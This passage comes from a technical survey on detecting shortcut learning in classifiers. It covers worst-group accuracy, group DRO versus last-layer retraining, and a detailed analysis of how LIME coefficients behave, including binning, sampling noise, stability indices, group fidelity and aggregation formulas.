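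Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found a similar problem in image classifiers trained on eight planted shortcuts. Randomizing one shortcut rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions detected no shortcuts in three of five training runs, while a test that measured the change in the classifier's numerical score detected all eight. The probabilities that LIME usually explains have the same weakness to some degree, because they barely change when the remaining shortcuts keep them close to 0 or 1.

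A feature that matters only for a small group can rank low when reliance is averaged over everyone. Suppose a model uses a potassium flag, coded −1 or +1, for the 2% of patients on dialysis and ignores it for everyone else. Flipping the flag moves the output by 2 for a dialysis patient, but the average change over all patients is 0.04. If scrambling the flag cuts accuracy among dialysis patients from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by just 0.8 percentage points. The flag would rank near the bottom on both measures, although it may determine the prediction for dialysis patients.

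The model's reliance on the flag would not show up as poor performance on dialysis patients, because the model does well on them by using the flag. Computing output dependence and accuracy loss separately for each group would reveal it.

### Changing, scrambling and deleting features

The most direct test is to change one feature of a real case and compare the model's outputs before and after. Repeating this over many cases gives the average change, for everyone or for one group at a time.

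This test can be exact when researchers assemble the images from layers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which each picture shows a car, a background and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes matched pairs of these pictures by replacing only the background layer, so the car and the second object are identical in both. Any difference in the model's output must come from the background.

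Li and colleagues also tested a shortcut already present in ImageNet, a large photo collection in which many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Heat maps had already highlighted the watermark, but the edit showed how much it changed the predictions.

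The features in a patient record are related, so changing one alone can produce an unrealistic patient. If an analyst changes a patient's age from 80 to 5, the record still has the body weight, diagnoses and prescriptions of an 80-year-old. The training data contains no such patient, so the model's output is extrapolation. Two models that give the same output for every real patient can give different outputs for impossible ones, as happens with the duplicate ward columns. Scrambling one column creates patients who are on two wards at once, and the result depends on how training happened to split the model's weight between the columns.

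One way to avoid this is to take the replacement value from a patient who is similar in all other respects. But when two columns are duplicates, a similar patient always has the same ward code, so the replacement changes nothing and both columns score zero, even if the model uses only those two. Ordinary scrambling measures how the fitted formula responds to a column, while the restricted version measures what the column adds once the others are known. Either can be useful, but a study that compares two models needs to use the same version for both and report which one.

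Deleting a feature means putting something in its place, and the replacement can also carry information. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. They blacked out the top half to see whether the network could use the bottom. They warn that the network may treat the blank area as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. In hospital data, a missing blood test can be just as informative, since doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about.

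An analyst can also drop the column and retrain the model. This avoids creating impossible patients, but the result describes a new model. It shows whether the other columns can replace the missing one, so if two ward columns are duplicates, dropping either would not reduce performance.

### Planted shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

Analysts of real data seldom know which features a model should avoid, so researchers often plant a shortcut. They make a feature agree with the outcome in, say, 95% of the training cases, train the model, and then test it on cases where that link is broken. In UrbanCars, the background and the second object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both mislead in only 0.25% of the training images. With a planted shortcut, the analyst knows the right answer, but planted shortcuts are often simpler and more conspicuous than those in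 real records, so a method that detects a planted ward code may still miss a subtle pattern in how one hospital's staff code their records.

The usual score for such tests is worst-group accuracy. The analyst groups the test cases by outcome and shortcut value, computes each group's accuracy, and reports the lowest. Every case is either real or drawn from the dataset with the planted shortcut, so extrapolation is less of a concern.

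Low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the model relies on the shortcut. In the running example, suppose the noise in the laboratory value had a standard deviation of 3 for patients with a misleading ward code. A model that ignored the ward code would then be right about only 63% of them. High worst-group accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses meaningful features, either. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that this kind of evaluation mainly confirms that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, and that removing one shortcut can push a model toward another that nobody has identified.

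### What robust training changes inside a network

When a robustly trained network does better on its worst group, it may have learned to represent the useful features better, or it may just give different weights to the features it already had. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) distinguished these possibilities by retraining only the last layer, a technique Kirichenko and colleagues had introduced.

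They trained one network with ERM and another with group DRO. They then froze each network except for its final layer, which they replaced with a logistic regression on the values in the last hidden layer. They fitted this regression on held-out data in which every group had the same number of cases, so the shortcut no longer predicted the outcome. If training with group DRO had produced much better representations of the useful features, its network should still have performed better.

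The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The group DRO results use early stopping. The tasks are to classify birds, hair color in celebrity photographs, the logical relation between two sentences, the toxicity of comments, and land use in satellite images.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, last layer retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
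| CelebA hair color | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| FMOW satellite images | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |

After the last layer is retrained, the ERM and group DRO networks are within two percentage points of each other on every dataset. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by weighting learned features better in the last layer. That weighting depends heavily on early stopping. Without early stopping, group DRO reached only 68.5% on Waterbirds, about the same as ERM. Retraining the last layer raised this to 88.2%, so the network still contained useful information that its last layer had stopped using well.

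The claim that robust training learns better features is therefore separate from the claim that it makes a model rely on different features. The results are evidence against the first claim, at least for these datasets, but are compatible with the second. A LIME ranking can correctly show that the output depends less on a shortcut even if both networks represent the same features internally. The distinction mostly doesn't apply to a logistic regression on a table, because the columns are the representation and the objective can change only their weights.

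The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than the others because the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to a network that had never been trained on Waterbirds and got 88.2% worst-group accuracy, so ERM and group DRO had little left to learn about birds. On the other datasets, training on the task improved the representation for every model they examined.

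Kirichenko and colleagues show more directly that an ERM network can learn a feature it barely uses. They trained a network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they put the same birds on a plain gray background. The network's scores were close to the sum of one score for the bird and another for the background, so a strong background score could outweigh the bird score.

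They found something similar in networks that had not been pretrained, using the pictures with a digit in the top half. When the digit always matched the outcome in training, the networks had 0% accuracy in the worst group. Yet a new classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could still identify what the bottom half showed well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. It did much worse with photographs of cars and trucks, where the useful feature was far harder to learn than the shortcut.

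The last-layer account holds up less well on medical images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer re-training to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions in the training data had a colored patch next to them, but none of the malignant ones did. Le and colleagues therefore added patches to images of malignant lesions to create the missing group for validation and testing.

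| Group | Accuracy with ERM | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Accuracy on the original worst group rose by 21 percentage points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17. After retraining, accuracy was also much higher with a patch than without one for both benign and malignant lesions, possibly because the added patches looked different from the original ones and the new last layer could have used that difference as another shortcut.

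Le and colleagues also looked at single neurons. Retraining removed some that responded only to patches. It kept others that responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one. Changing the weights of the last layer cannot separate two features that share a neuron. This evidence comes from activation maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate. The maps also don't show how much the final prediction depends on the patch. Comparing predictions for the same lesion with and without a patch would measure that directly.

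Chest X-rays are an exception for another reason. In the dataset Izmailov and colleagues used, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, and there were no known images of healthy patients with one. This made a balanced dataset impossible, and it meant that a model relying on the drain would not necessarily do worse on any other group. Retraining the last layer raised the worst-group AUC only from 68.8 to 71.6. AUC measures how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

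Alavi's more recent experiments suggest that whether the last-layer account holds depends heavily on the network's starting weights. In one experiment, a network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts that were all easier to learn than the animals. Training the whole network on images with randomized shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer of the ERM network gave 19.0%. With a pretrained network and bird photographs, the corresponding figures were 98.2% and 95.7%. Reweighting the last layer can't recover a useful feature that the ERM network has hardly learned.

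### One shortcut in place of another

Removing one shortcut can increase the accuracy drop caused by another. Li and colleagues trained group DRO on UrbanCars with labels for the background, the second object, or both. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below its level on ordinary data when each cue was misleading.

| Training | Only background misleads | Only second object misleads | Both mislead |
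|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With only background labels, the drop for a misleading background shrank to less than a third, but the drop for a misleading object more than doubled. The reverse happened with only object labels. Li and colleagues conclude that mitigating one shortcut increases reliance on the other.

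Alavi shows that the same pattern can appear without any increase in reliance. Suppose a classifier adds three scores: 2 from the car, 1.5 from the background and 3 from the second object. A score is negative if its feature points to the wrong class. When only the object is misleading, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. If training removes the background's contribution, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier is wrong. The object still contributes 3, but the background no longer helps offset it. When the background and the object are both misleading, removing the background's contribution raises the total from −2.5 to −1, which fits the smaller drops in the last column of the table.

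Alavi proves that, in logistic regression, randomizing one shortcut in the training data sets its coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged if the features are independent of each other given the outcome. The running example meets that condition if its noise is normally distributed. With balanced outcomes and unlimited data, logistic regression gives the laboratory value a coefficient of 2 and the ward code a coefficient of about 2.2. Equal group weights reduce the ward code's coefficient to zero, but the laboratory value's stays at 2. In the earlier calculation, which used squared loss, the laboratory value's coefficient rose from 0.26 to 0.50. Whether a robust model relies more on the remaining features can therefore depend on the loss function.

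Alavi found the same trade-off in experiments on bird photographs with two planted shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Randomizing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy in the group where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. This doesn't rule out a real increase in reliance in the UrbanCars experiments, since group DRO is a different procedure and deep networks can learn new features during training. Swapping only the second object in the same pictures and comparing how much each model's output changes would help distinguish the two explanations.

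### Lower sensitivity to every feature

Training can also make a model less responsive to both the shortcut and the useful features. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reports relevant figures for methods that mark some pixels as irrelevant and penalize the model for using them. These are not DRO experiments. One method, "right for the right reasons", penalizes the gradient for the marked pixels, which is the rate at which the output changes as those pixels change.

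Ghitu and colleagues list a quantity $\delta$ for the shortcut and for the core features, as they call the useful ones, under the heading of robustness to perturbation. It would be easy to take $\delta$ for the change in the model's output. What it actually bounds is the change in the gradient within a small region around an image:

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)-\nabla_{x'}f(x')\|\le\delta$$

The reported $\delta$ is the average gap between guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the gradient. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its $\delta$ can be zero however large its coefficients are. The ERM model in the running example would score zero for the ward code, its most important feature. The bounds can also be much wider than the gradient's actual variation.

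| Data and training | $\delta$, shortcut | $\delta$, core features | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a planted patch, ERM | 497.44 | 332.3 | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| Digits with a planted patch, gradient penalty | 4.35 | 7.7 | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Skin lesions, ERM | 0.423 | 0.45 | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Skin lesions, gradient penalty | 0.00167 | 0.002 | 72.5% | 63.0% |

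On the digits, $\delta$ fell by a factor of 114 for the shortcut and 43 for the core features, and accuracy improved greatly. On the skin lesions, both values fell by a factor of more than 200, and their order did not change. Ghitu and colleagues interpret this as the model having become insensitive to the whole image. The fall in average accuracy supports that interpretation, although $\delta$ alone could not establish it. Worst-group accuracy still rose by 11 percentage points, so someone looking only at that number might have concluded that the model had switched from relying on the patch to relying on the lesion.

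A feature ranking can miss this kind of change. Comparing the size of the output changes for each feature, along with accuracy in every group, is more likely to catch it.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Direct tests need some idea of which feature to change, so explanation methods are attractive for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including when the task is to identify spurious features. The result holds for moderately rich model classes, a condition neural networks easily meet.

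It applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and some baseline output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Examples are SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the case.

Completeness can be a problem even in a model with a single feature. If the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%, as before, the feature must get the whole +5 percentage points. It gets the same score whether a small increase in the feature would raise the patient's risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. Running the model again with a slightly higher value would show which of these happens. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely first, and find that simple repeated evaluations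 of the model can then outperform more complex attribution methods.

LIME as analysts usually run it is not complete, because its coefficients need not add up to the difference from a baseline. A theorem about complete and linear methods therefore doesn't automatically apply to it. In the one-feature example, if LIME treats the feature as a number and keeps its altered copies close to the patient, its coefficient approximates the local slope and would distinguish a rising risk from a falling one. If the copies are spread more widely, the coefficient can have the opposite sign for the same patient and model.

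## What a LIME coefficient measures and how much it varies

By default, the standard LIME software for tabular data cuts every numerical feature into bins and draws samples from the whole range of the data. The coefficient therefore does not measure a local slope, although many readers assume it does.

### From a patient to a coefficient

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes the public LIME software almost exactly as it runs. The software starts from reference data, usually the training set. It splits each numerical feature at its quartiles into four bins and records the mean and spread of the reference data in each bin.

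LIME then makes 5,000 copies of the patient and draws new values for each one. For a numerical feature, it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. For a categorical feature, such as the ward code, it draws each category as often as it occurs in the reference data. Because LIME draws each feature separately, a copy can combine values that no real patient could have.

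The model receives each copy's actual values, but the linear fit uses only binary indicators. The indicator $z_{ij}$ is 1 if copy $i$ falls in the same bin or category as the patient for feature $j$, and 0 otherwise.

If a copy differs from the patient in $k$ of the $d$ features, its weight in the fit is

$$\pi=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\Big),\qquad \nu=\sqrt{0.75\,d}$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. At this default width, a copy that differs in every single feature still has a weight of 0.51. The "local" in LIME's name is therefore generous for tabular data, because the fit covers the whole dataset with a mild preference for similar cases.

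If the analyst wants a short explanation, LIME next selects a few features, often with the lasso, a regression whose ℓ1 penalty sets some coefficients to zero. The last step is a weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with an ℓ2 penalty:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

The default penalty is $\lambda=1$. With 5,000 copies and the default width, Garreau and von Luxburg found its effect too small to notice.

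### What the coefficient converges to

As the number of copies grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values. For a wide kernel and no feature selection, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula simplifies to

$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ in the patient's bin}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ in another bin}\big]$$

A coefficient of 0.1 for blood pressure means that the model's average output is 0.1 higher for LIME's copies in the patient's blood pressure bin than for those outside it. It doesn't measure how the output would change if the patient's blood pressure rose slightly. Two patients who fall in the same bin for every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, and a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero.

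If the model is linear and has coefficient $w_j$ for feature $j$, the result holds at any kernel width:

$$\beta_j=w_j\Big(\mu_{j,b^*}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\neq b^*}\mu_{j,b}\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the number of bins, $\mu_{j,b}$ is the average value of the copies in bin $b$, and $b^*$ is the patient's bin. The LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient, but the factor in brackets depends on the patient's bin.

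In the running example, suppose the noise is normally distributed and half the patients deteriorate. The quartiles of the laboratory value are then about −1.05, 0 and 1.05. The factor is ±2.57 in the outer bins and ±0.69 in the inner ones. The ward code has only two values, so its factor is ±2. The table gives the size of the LIME coefficients for three of the earlier linear models.

| Training | Model's coefficients (laboratory, ward) | LIME, laboratory value, outer bins | LIME, laboratory value, inner bins | LIME, ward code |
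|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 19% of weight on misleading codes | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Group DRO | 0.50, 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The model in the middle row applies the same formula to every patient, but LIME ranks the laboratory value first for half of them and the ward code first for the other half.

The factor can also be zero. If the laboratory value were split into five bins instead of four, its coefficient would be zero for a patient in the middle bin, however heavily the model used that value, because the bins on either side balance each other. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten evenly spread features. Going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero for the example they explained.

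### The difference between two models

For a comparison of learners, the most useful property of LIME is that its coefficients are linear in the model's outputs. Let $Z$ be the matrix of the $z_{ij}$, $W$ the diagonal matrix of weights, and $\mathbf f$ the list of the model's outputs for the copies. Leaving out the intercept, which doesn't affect the argument, the ridge solution is

$$\hat\beta(f)=A\,\mathbf f,\qquad A=(Z^\top WZ+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top W$$

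The matrix $A$ depends on the copies, bins, weights and penalty, but not on the model. If two models $f$ and $g$ share all of these, then

$$\hat\beta(f)-\hat\beta(g)=A(\mathbf f-\mathbf g)=\hat\beta(f-g)$$

Subtracting one model's LIME coefficients from another's gives the LIME coefficients for the difference between the two models' outputs. Similarly, averaging the coefficients of ten retrained models gives the coefficients for their average output.

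This property also removes much of the sampling noise. In the running example, the error in the ward code's LIME coefficient is $w_1\varepsilon$, where $w_1$ is the model's coefficient for the laboratory value and $\varepsilon$ depends only on the copies. This error arises because copies with the patient's ward code happen to have slightly higher or lower laboratory values than the other copies. For a patient in an outer bin, $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of about 0.025.

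With separate copies for the ERM and group DRO models, the difference between their ward coefficients has a standard deviation of 0.014. Using the same copies for both models reduces it to 0.006. Sharing copies helps much more when the models are similar. If the two values of $w_1$ were 0.26 and 0.27, sharing would reduce the standard deviation from 0.009 to 0.00025. Sharing would increase it if the two models used the laboratory value in opposite directions, but that is unlikely for two models trained on the same patients.

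*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* used LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people before and after cutting age into bins. It reset the random seed so that each person had the same perturbed copies both times. Cutting age into ten equal-width bins changed its LIME coefficient by a median of 0.0001, while rerunning LIME on the unchanged model with another seed changed it by 0.0023. With separate copies, this variation would have hidden the effect of the bins. Rerunning LIME also changed the rankings more than binning did, because only the binning comparison used shared copies. The median rank correlation was 0.944 between seeds and at least 0.986 between the original and binned versions.

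Several default settings break the property:

- LIME draws new copies at every call. The analyst has to reset the seed before each patient, for both models.
- Feature selection is on by default, and it depends on the model. Suppose two models would get coefficients of (0.50, 0.30, 0.29) and (0.50, 0.29, 0.30), and LIME keeps the top two. The explanations become (0.50, 0.30, 0) and (0.50, 0, 0.30), so a difference of 0.01 turns into one of 0.30.
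- The bins come from whatever reference data the analyst supplies. If the robust model was trained on data with extra copies of a rare group, passing each model's own training set to LIME gives the two models different quartiles. The same happens with data from different sites.

The ridge penalty does no harm as long as it is the same for both models. But taking absolute values afterwards breaks linearity, so noise that would have canceled out can inflate the scores.

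LIME coefficients are linear in the output being explained, which for a classifier is usually a probability. If robust training pulls every probability halfway toward 0.5, all the coefficients halve, even though the model may still use the features in the same proportions.

The gap between two models' LIME coefficients also depends on their outputs for LIME's copies, which needn't resemble real patients. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the distance between two explanations is at most a constant times the largest gap between the models' outputs anywhere in the range of the bins. For ten features and default settings the constant is about 14, so models whose outputs never differ by more than 0.01 in that range have coefficient vectors at most 0.14 apart. But models that agree on real patients can still have different coefficients. With the duplicate ward columns, a model that uses only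 the first column gets LIME coefficients of (1.18, 0), and one that uses only the second gets (0, 1.18).

### Variation between repeated runs

An explanation can change because of new random copies, a small change in the patient's data, a different setting or a different model. Knab and colleagues warn that a user who sees an unstable explanation can't tell which of these is responsible. Using more copies reduces only the variation that comes from drawing them at random.

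Feature selection increases the variation between runs. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 copies per run and the lasso selecting five features. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and their order varied. The lasso adds whichever feature correlates best with what the fit has not yet explained, so when two features are nearly tied, the choice between them depends on which copies were drawn.

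S-LIME tests whether the leading feature's advantage is larger than chance would explain at each selection step. If it isn't, S-LIME estimates how many copies would make the advantage significant and starts again with that many. For example, if 1,000 copies give a test statistic of 1 and significance requires 1.645, it needs about $1000\times1.645^2\approx2{,}700$ copies. Two equally important features would need an unlimited number, so the analyst has to set a maximum. In a comparison of two models, S-LIME could choose a different number of copies for each, and the analyst would have to rerun both with the larger set so that they use the same copies.

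Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures of agreement between runs:

- The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common.
- The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient. For each feature, it takes the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and then averages over the features.

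Both indices range from 0 to 100. Visani and colleagues tested them on a boosted-tree model of loan defaults with 20 features, running LIME ten times and keeping seven features in each explanation. One choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave consistent explanations, while another gave a different explanation on almost every run.

VSI ignores the order of the features, and it is always 100 if LIME keeps all of them. Picking seven of 20 features at random would give a VSI of about 35, so that is a more sensible baseline than zero.

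A more serious problem with CSI is that a very noisy explanation can have an excellent score. If two coefficients have the same true value and accurate confidence intervals of equal width, the intervals overlap more than 99% of the time, however wide they are. A low score mainly indicates that the coefficients vary more than their confidence intervals allow for, perhaps because different runs selected different sets of other features.

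A more direct approach is to measure how far down a ranking the order holds. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explanation method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tabular datasets. They estimated the distribution of each feature's score and measured how much these distributions overlapped. For example, if two features' scores differ on average by one standard deviation of the noise, a single run puts them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

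For a random forest, the reliable part of SHAP's ranking was at least as long as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. LIME's was at least as long as SHAP's in 0% to 36%. Features near the bottom overlapped more than those near the top. Similarly, in the income study, the top three features usually stayed the same between LIME runs even though the full order changed. A comparison of learners based on ranks eight and nine is therefore much less reliable than one based on the first two.

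Stability also depends on the model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations for four kinds of tree-based model. On employee attrition data, the score was 0.745 for a random forest but 0.524 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) computed LIME's VSI for two classifiers on the same datasets and found a correlation of only about 0.43 between the two classifiers' scores. An analyst therefore can't assume that LIME explanations are as noisy for the robust model as for the ERM model.

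### Small weights and the ridge penalty

On images, much of the instability comes from the distance weights. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) traced it in *GLIME* to the default kernel width of 0.25, which is far narrower than the one for tables. LIME divides the image into regions and makes copies in which each region has a 50% chance of being blanked out. With 20 regions, a copy with ten blanked out has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a copy with one blanked out has a weight of only about $10^{-7}$, and only about one copy in 50,000 has one or no regions blanked out.

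The squared-error term in the regression then nearly vanishes, while the ridge penalty keeps its full size. The penalty pushes all the coefficients toward zero, and small random differences in sampling determine their order. When Tan and colleagues compared the top 20 regions from different seeds, the overlap (shared regions divided by all regions in either list) was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies.

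Their remedy is to draw copies in proportion to their weights, so that most copies are close to the original and all of them count equally. This version converges to the same explanation as LIME but was stable after 200 to 400 copies.

This problem has little effect on tabular data at the default width. With 20 features, the weights of 5,000 copies add up to about 3,000, so a penalty of 1 barely shrinks the coefficients. But if an analyst reduces the width from 3.9 to 1 to get a more local explanation, the total weight falls to about 5, and the penalty removes roughly half of each coefficient. It also shrinks the difference between two models, which makes a real change harder to tell from noise.

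DLIME, a variant by Zafar and Khan (2019), clusters the training data and fits the linear model to real cases from the cluster nearest to the patient instead of to random copies. Repeated runs give the same result, and the linearity property holds without sampling noise for two models explained with the same cases. Visani and colleagues point out that the fit may be poor where training cases are few, as they often are in the small groups that robust training is meant to help.

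### Changes in the patient or the settings

Because LIME bins feature values, a small change in a patient's value affects the explanation only if it crosses a bin boundary. In the running example, raising a laboratory value from 0.90 to 1.00 leaves the ERM explanation unchanged apart from sampling noise. Raising it from 1.04 to 1.06 crosses a quartile boundary and increases its LIME coefficient from 0.18 to 0.68, although the model's output rises by only 0.005.

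Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) included a test of this kind when they compared explanation methods on four health datasets in *Explainability in action*. They added a little random noise to every field and measured how much the explanation changed. They caution that the result doesn't establish that explanations are stable under clinically meaningful variation, because they also added noise to fields that hold category codes. Overall, they found LIME's explanations simpler than SHAP's but less faithful to the model and more variable from patient to patient.

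The kernel width can change the conclusion even with unlimited copies. Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a model trained on wine data and found that one feature's coefficient changed sign. For a model that adds up one term per feature, the width makes no difference in the limit, so the disagreement comes from interactions between features. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also criticizes LIME for depending on arbitrary choices of width, distance and sampling distribution. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove this dependence. The only protection in a comparison is to use the same settings for both models and check whether the result holds at other widths.

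A stable explanation can also hide real differences between models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to sets of models that predict about equally well. On two datasets, SHAP ranked different features first in 10% to 12% of the comparisons between models, while LIME ranked the same feature first in almost all of them. The paper acknowledges that the models for the wine quality dataset may really have agreed. But LIME's wide default neighborhood could also produce this pattern by averaging away differences that affect only some cases.

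### Fidelity in different groups

Fidelity is how closely an explanation's simple model reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often LIME's linear model predicted the same class as the original model, separately for men and women or for racial groups. The table gives the average difference in fidelity between groups, in percentage points.

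| Prediction and groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

On the bar exam data, explanation fidelity for the neural network was 21.4 points lower in the worst-off group than on average. The gaps were mostly small for logistic regression, which a linear explanation can approximate well. On the intensive care data, explanations with fewer features had larger gaps.

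Balagopalan and colleagues also tried robust training, but on the explainer instead of the model. They fitted LIME's linear model twice, the second time with extra weight on the copies it had misclassified. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points often remained. The model being explained stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether robust training changes the features a model uses. Their more relevant finding is that gaps persisted when they balanced the groups in the original model's training data, so an analyst can't assume that a rebalanced model will be equally easy to explain for every group.

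This matters because a robust objective often changes the model most for a small group, and LIME may be least accurate for that group. The earlier potassium flag is an extreme case, since it moves the output by 2 but only for the 2% of patients on dialysis. Suppose the model has 15 features, including dialysis status. When LIME explains a dialysis patient, it draws dialysis status at random like every other feature, so only about 2% of the copies are on dialysis. The flag's coefficient is then about 0.04 instead of 2. It is also about 0.04 for a patient who isn't on dialysis, although the true effect is zero.

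If robust training stopped the model from using the flag, the LIME coefficient would change by only 0.04 for patients whose predictions had changed completely. Neither explaining only dialysis patients nor using more copies would help. Narrowing the kernel to 0.5 would raise the limiting coefficient to only 0.26, and the total weight of 5,000 copies would fall below 0.001, so the ridge penalty would shrink the coefficient to almost zero.

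Giving LIME reference data that contains only dialysis patients does work. Every copy is then on dialysis, and the flag's coefficient is 2. The analyst has to use the same reference data for both models and already suspect that dialysis patients are the group to look at.

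## How to read averaged absolute coefficients

A feature's averaged absolute coefficient depends on how strongly the model uses the feature, but also on LIME's sampling noise, the number of patients affected, the scale of the model's output and how the feature is stored in the data.

### Other ways to aggregate

For $n$ explained patients, the signed mean $M_j$ differs from the averaged absolute coefficient $I_j$ only in leaving out the absolute value:

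$$I_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|w_j^{(i)}\big|,\qquad M_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_j^{(i)}$$

Averaging signed coefficients across patients doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers risk when LIME uses its default quartile bins. Each coefficient compares the patient's bin with the other bins, so if predicted risk rises with age, the coefficient is positive for old patients and negative for young ones. Each bin holds a quarter of the patients, so with a wide kernel the coefficients average out to zero however predicted risk varies with age.

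For a yes/no feature, the signed mean can have the wrong sign. Suppose diabetes raises the model's average output by 0.2, and 29% of patients have it. The coefficient is +0.2 for them and −0.2 for everyone else, so the signed mean is −0.08. Averaging the coefficients separately for each bin or category shows the correct direction.

The paper that introduced LIME, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), used a third formula for text:

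$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|w_j^{(i)}\big|}$$

It was meant to pick a few documents to show a user, so that their explanations together covered the important words without much repetition. A word has a coefficient only in the documents that contain it, so the sum favors common words. If "the" has a coefficient of 0.01 in 1,000 documents and "refund" has 0.3 in 20, the sums are 10 and 6, and "the" ranks first.

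van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested this formula on two text classifiers. They deleted words from each document in the order of the global ranking and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The square-root ranking did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and the first few deletions did no better at all. Dividing each word's total by the number of documents in which it occurs worked much better. So did a formula that gives less weight to words whose scores are spread over many classes. The simple average was slightly ahead for sentiment, which has two classes, and the other formula was ahead for newsgroup posts, which have 20.

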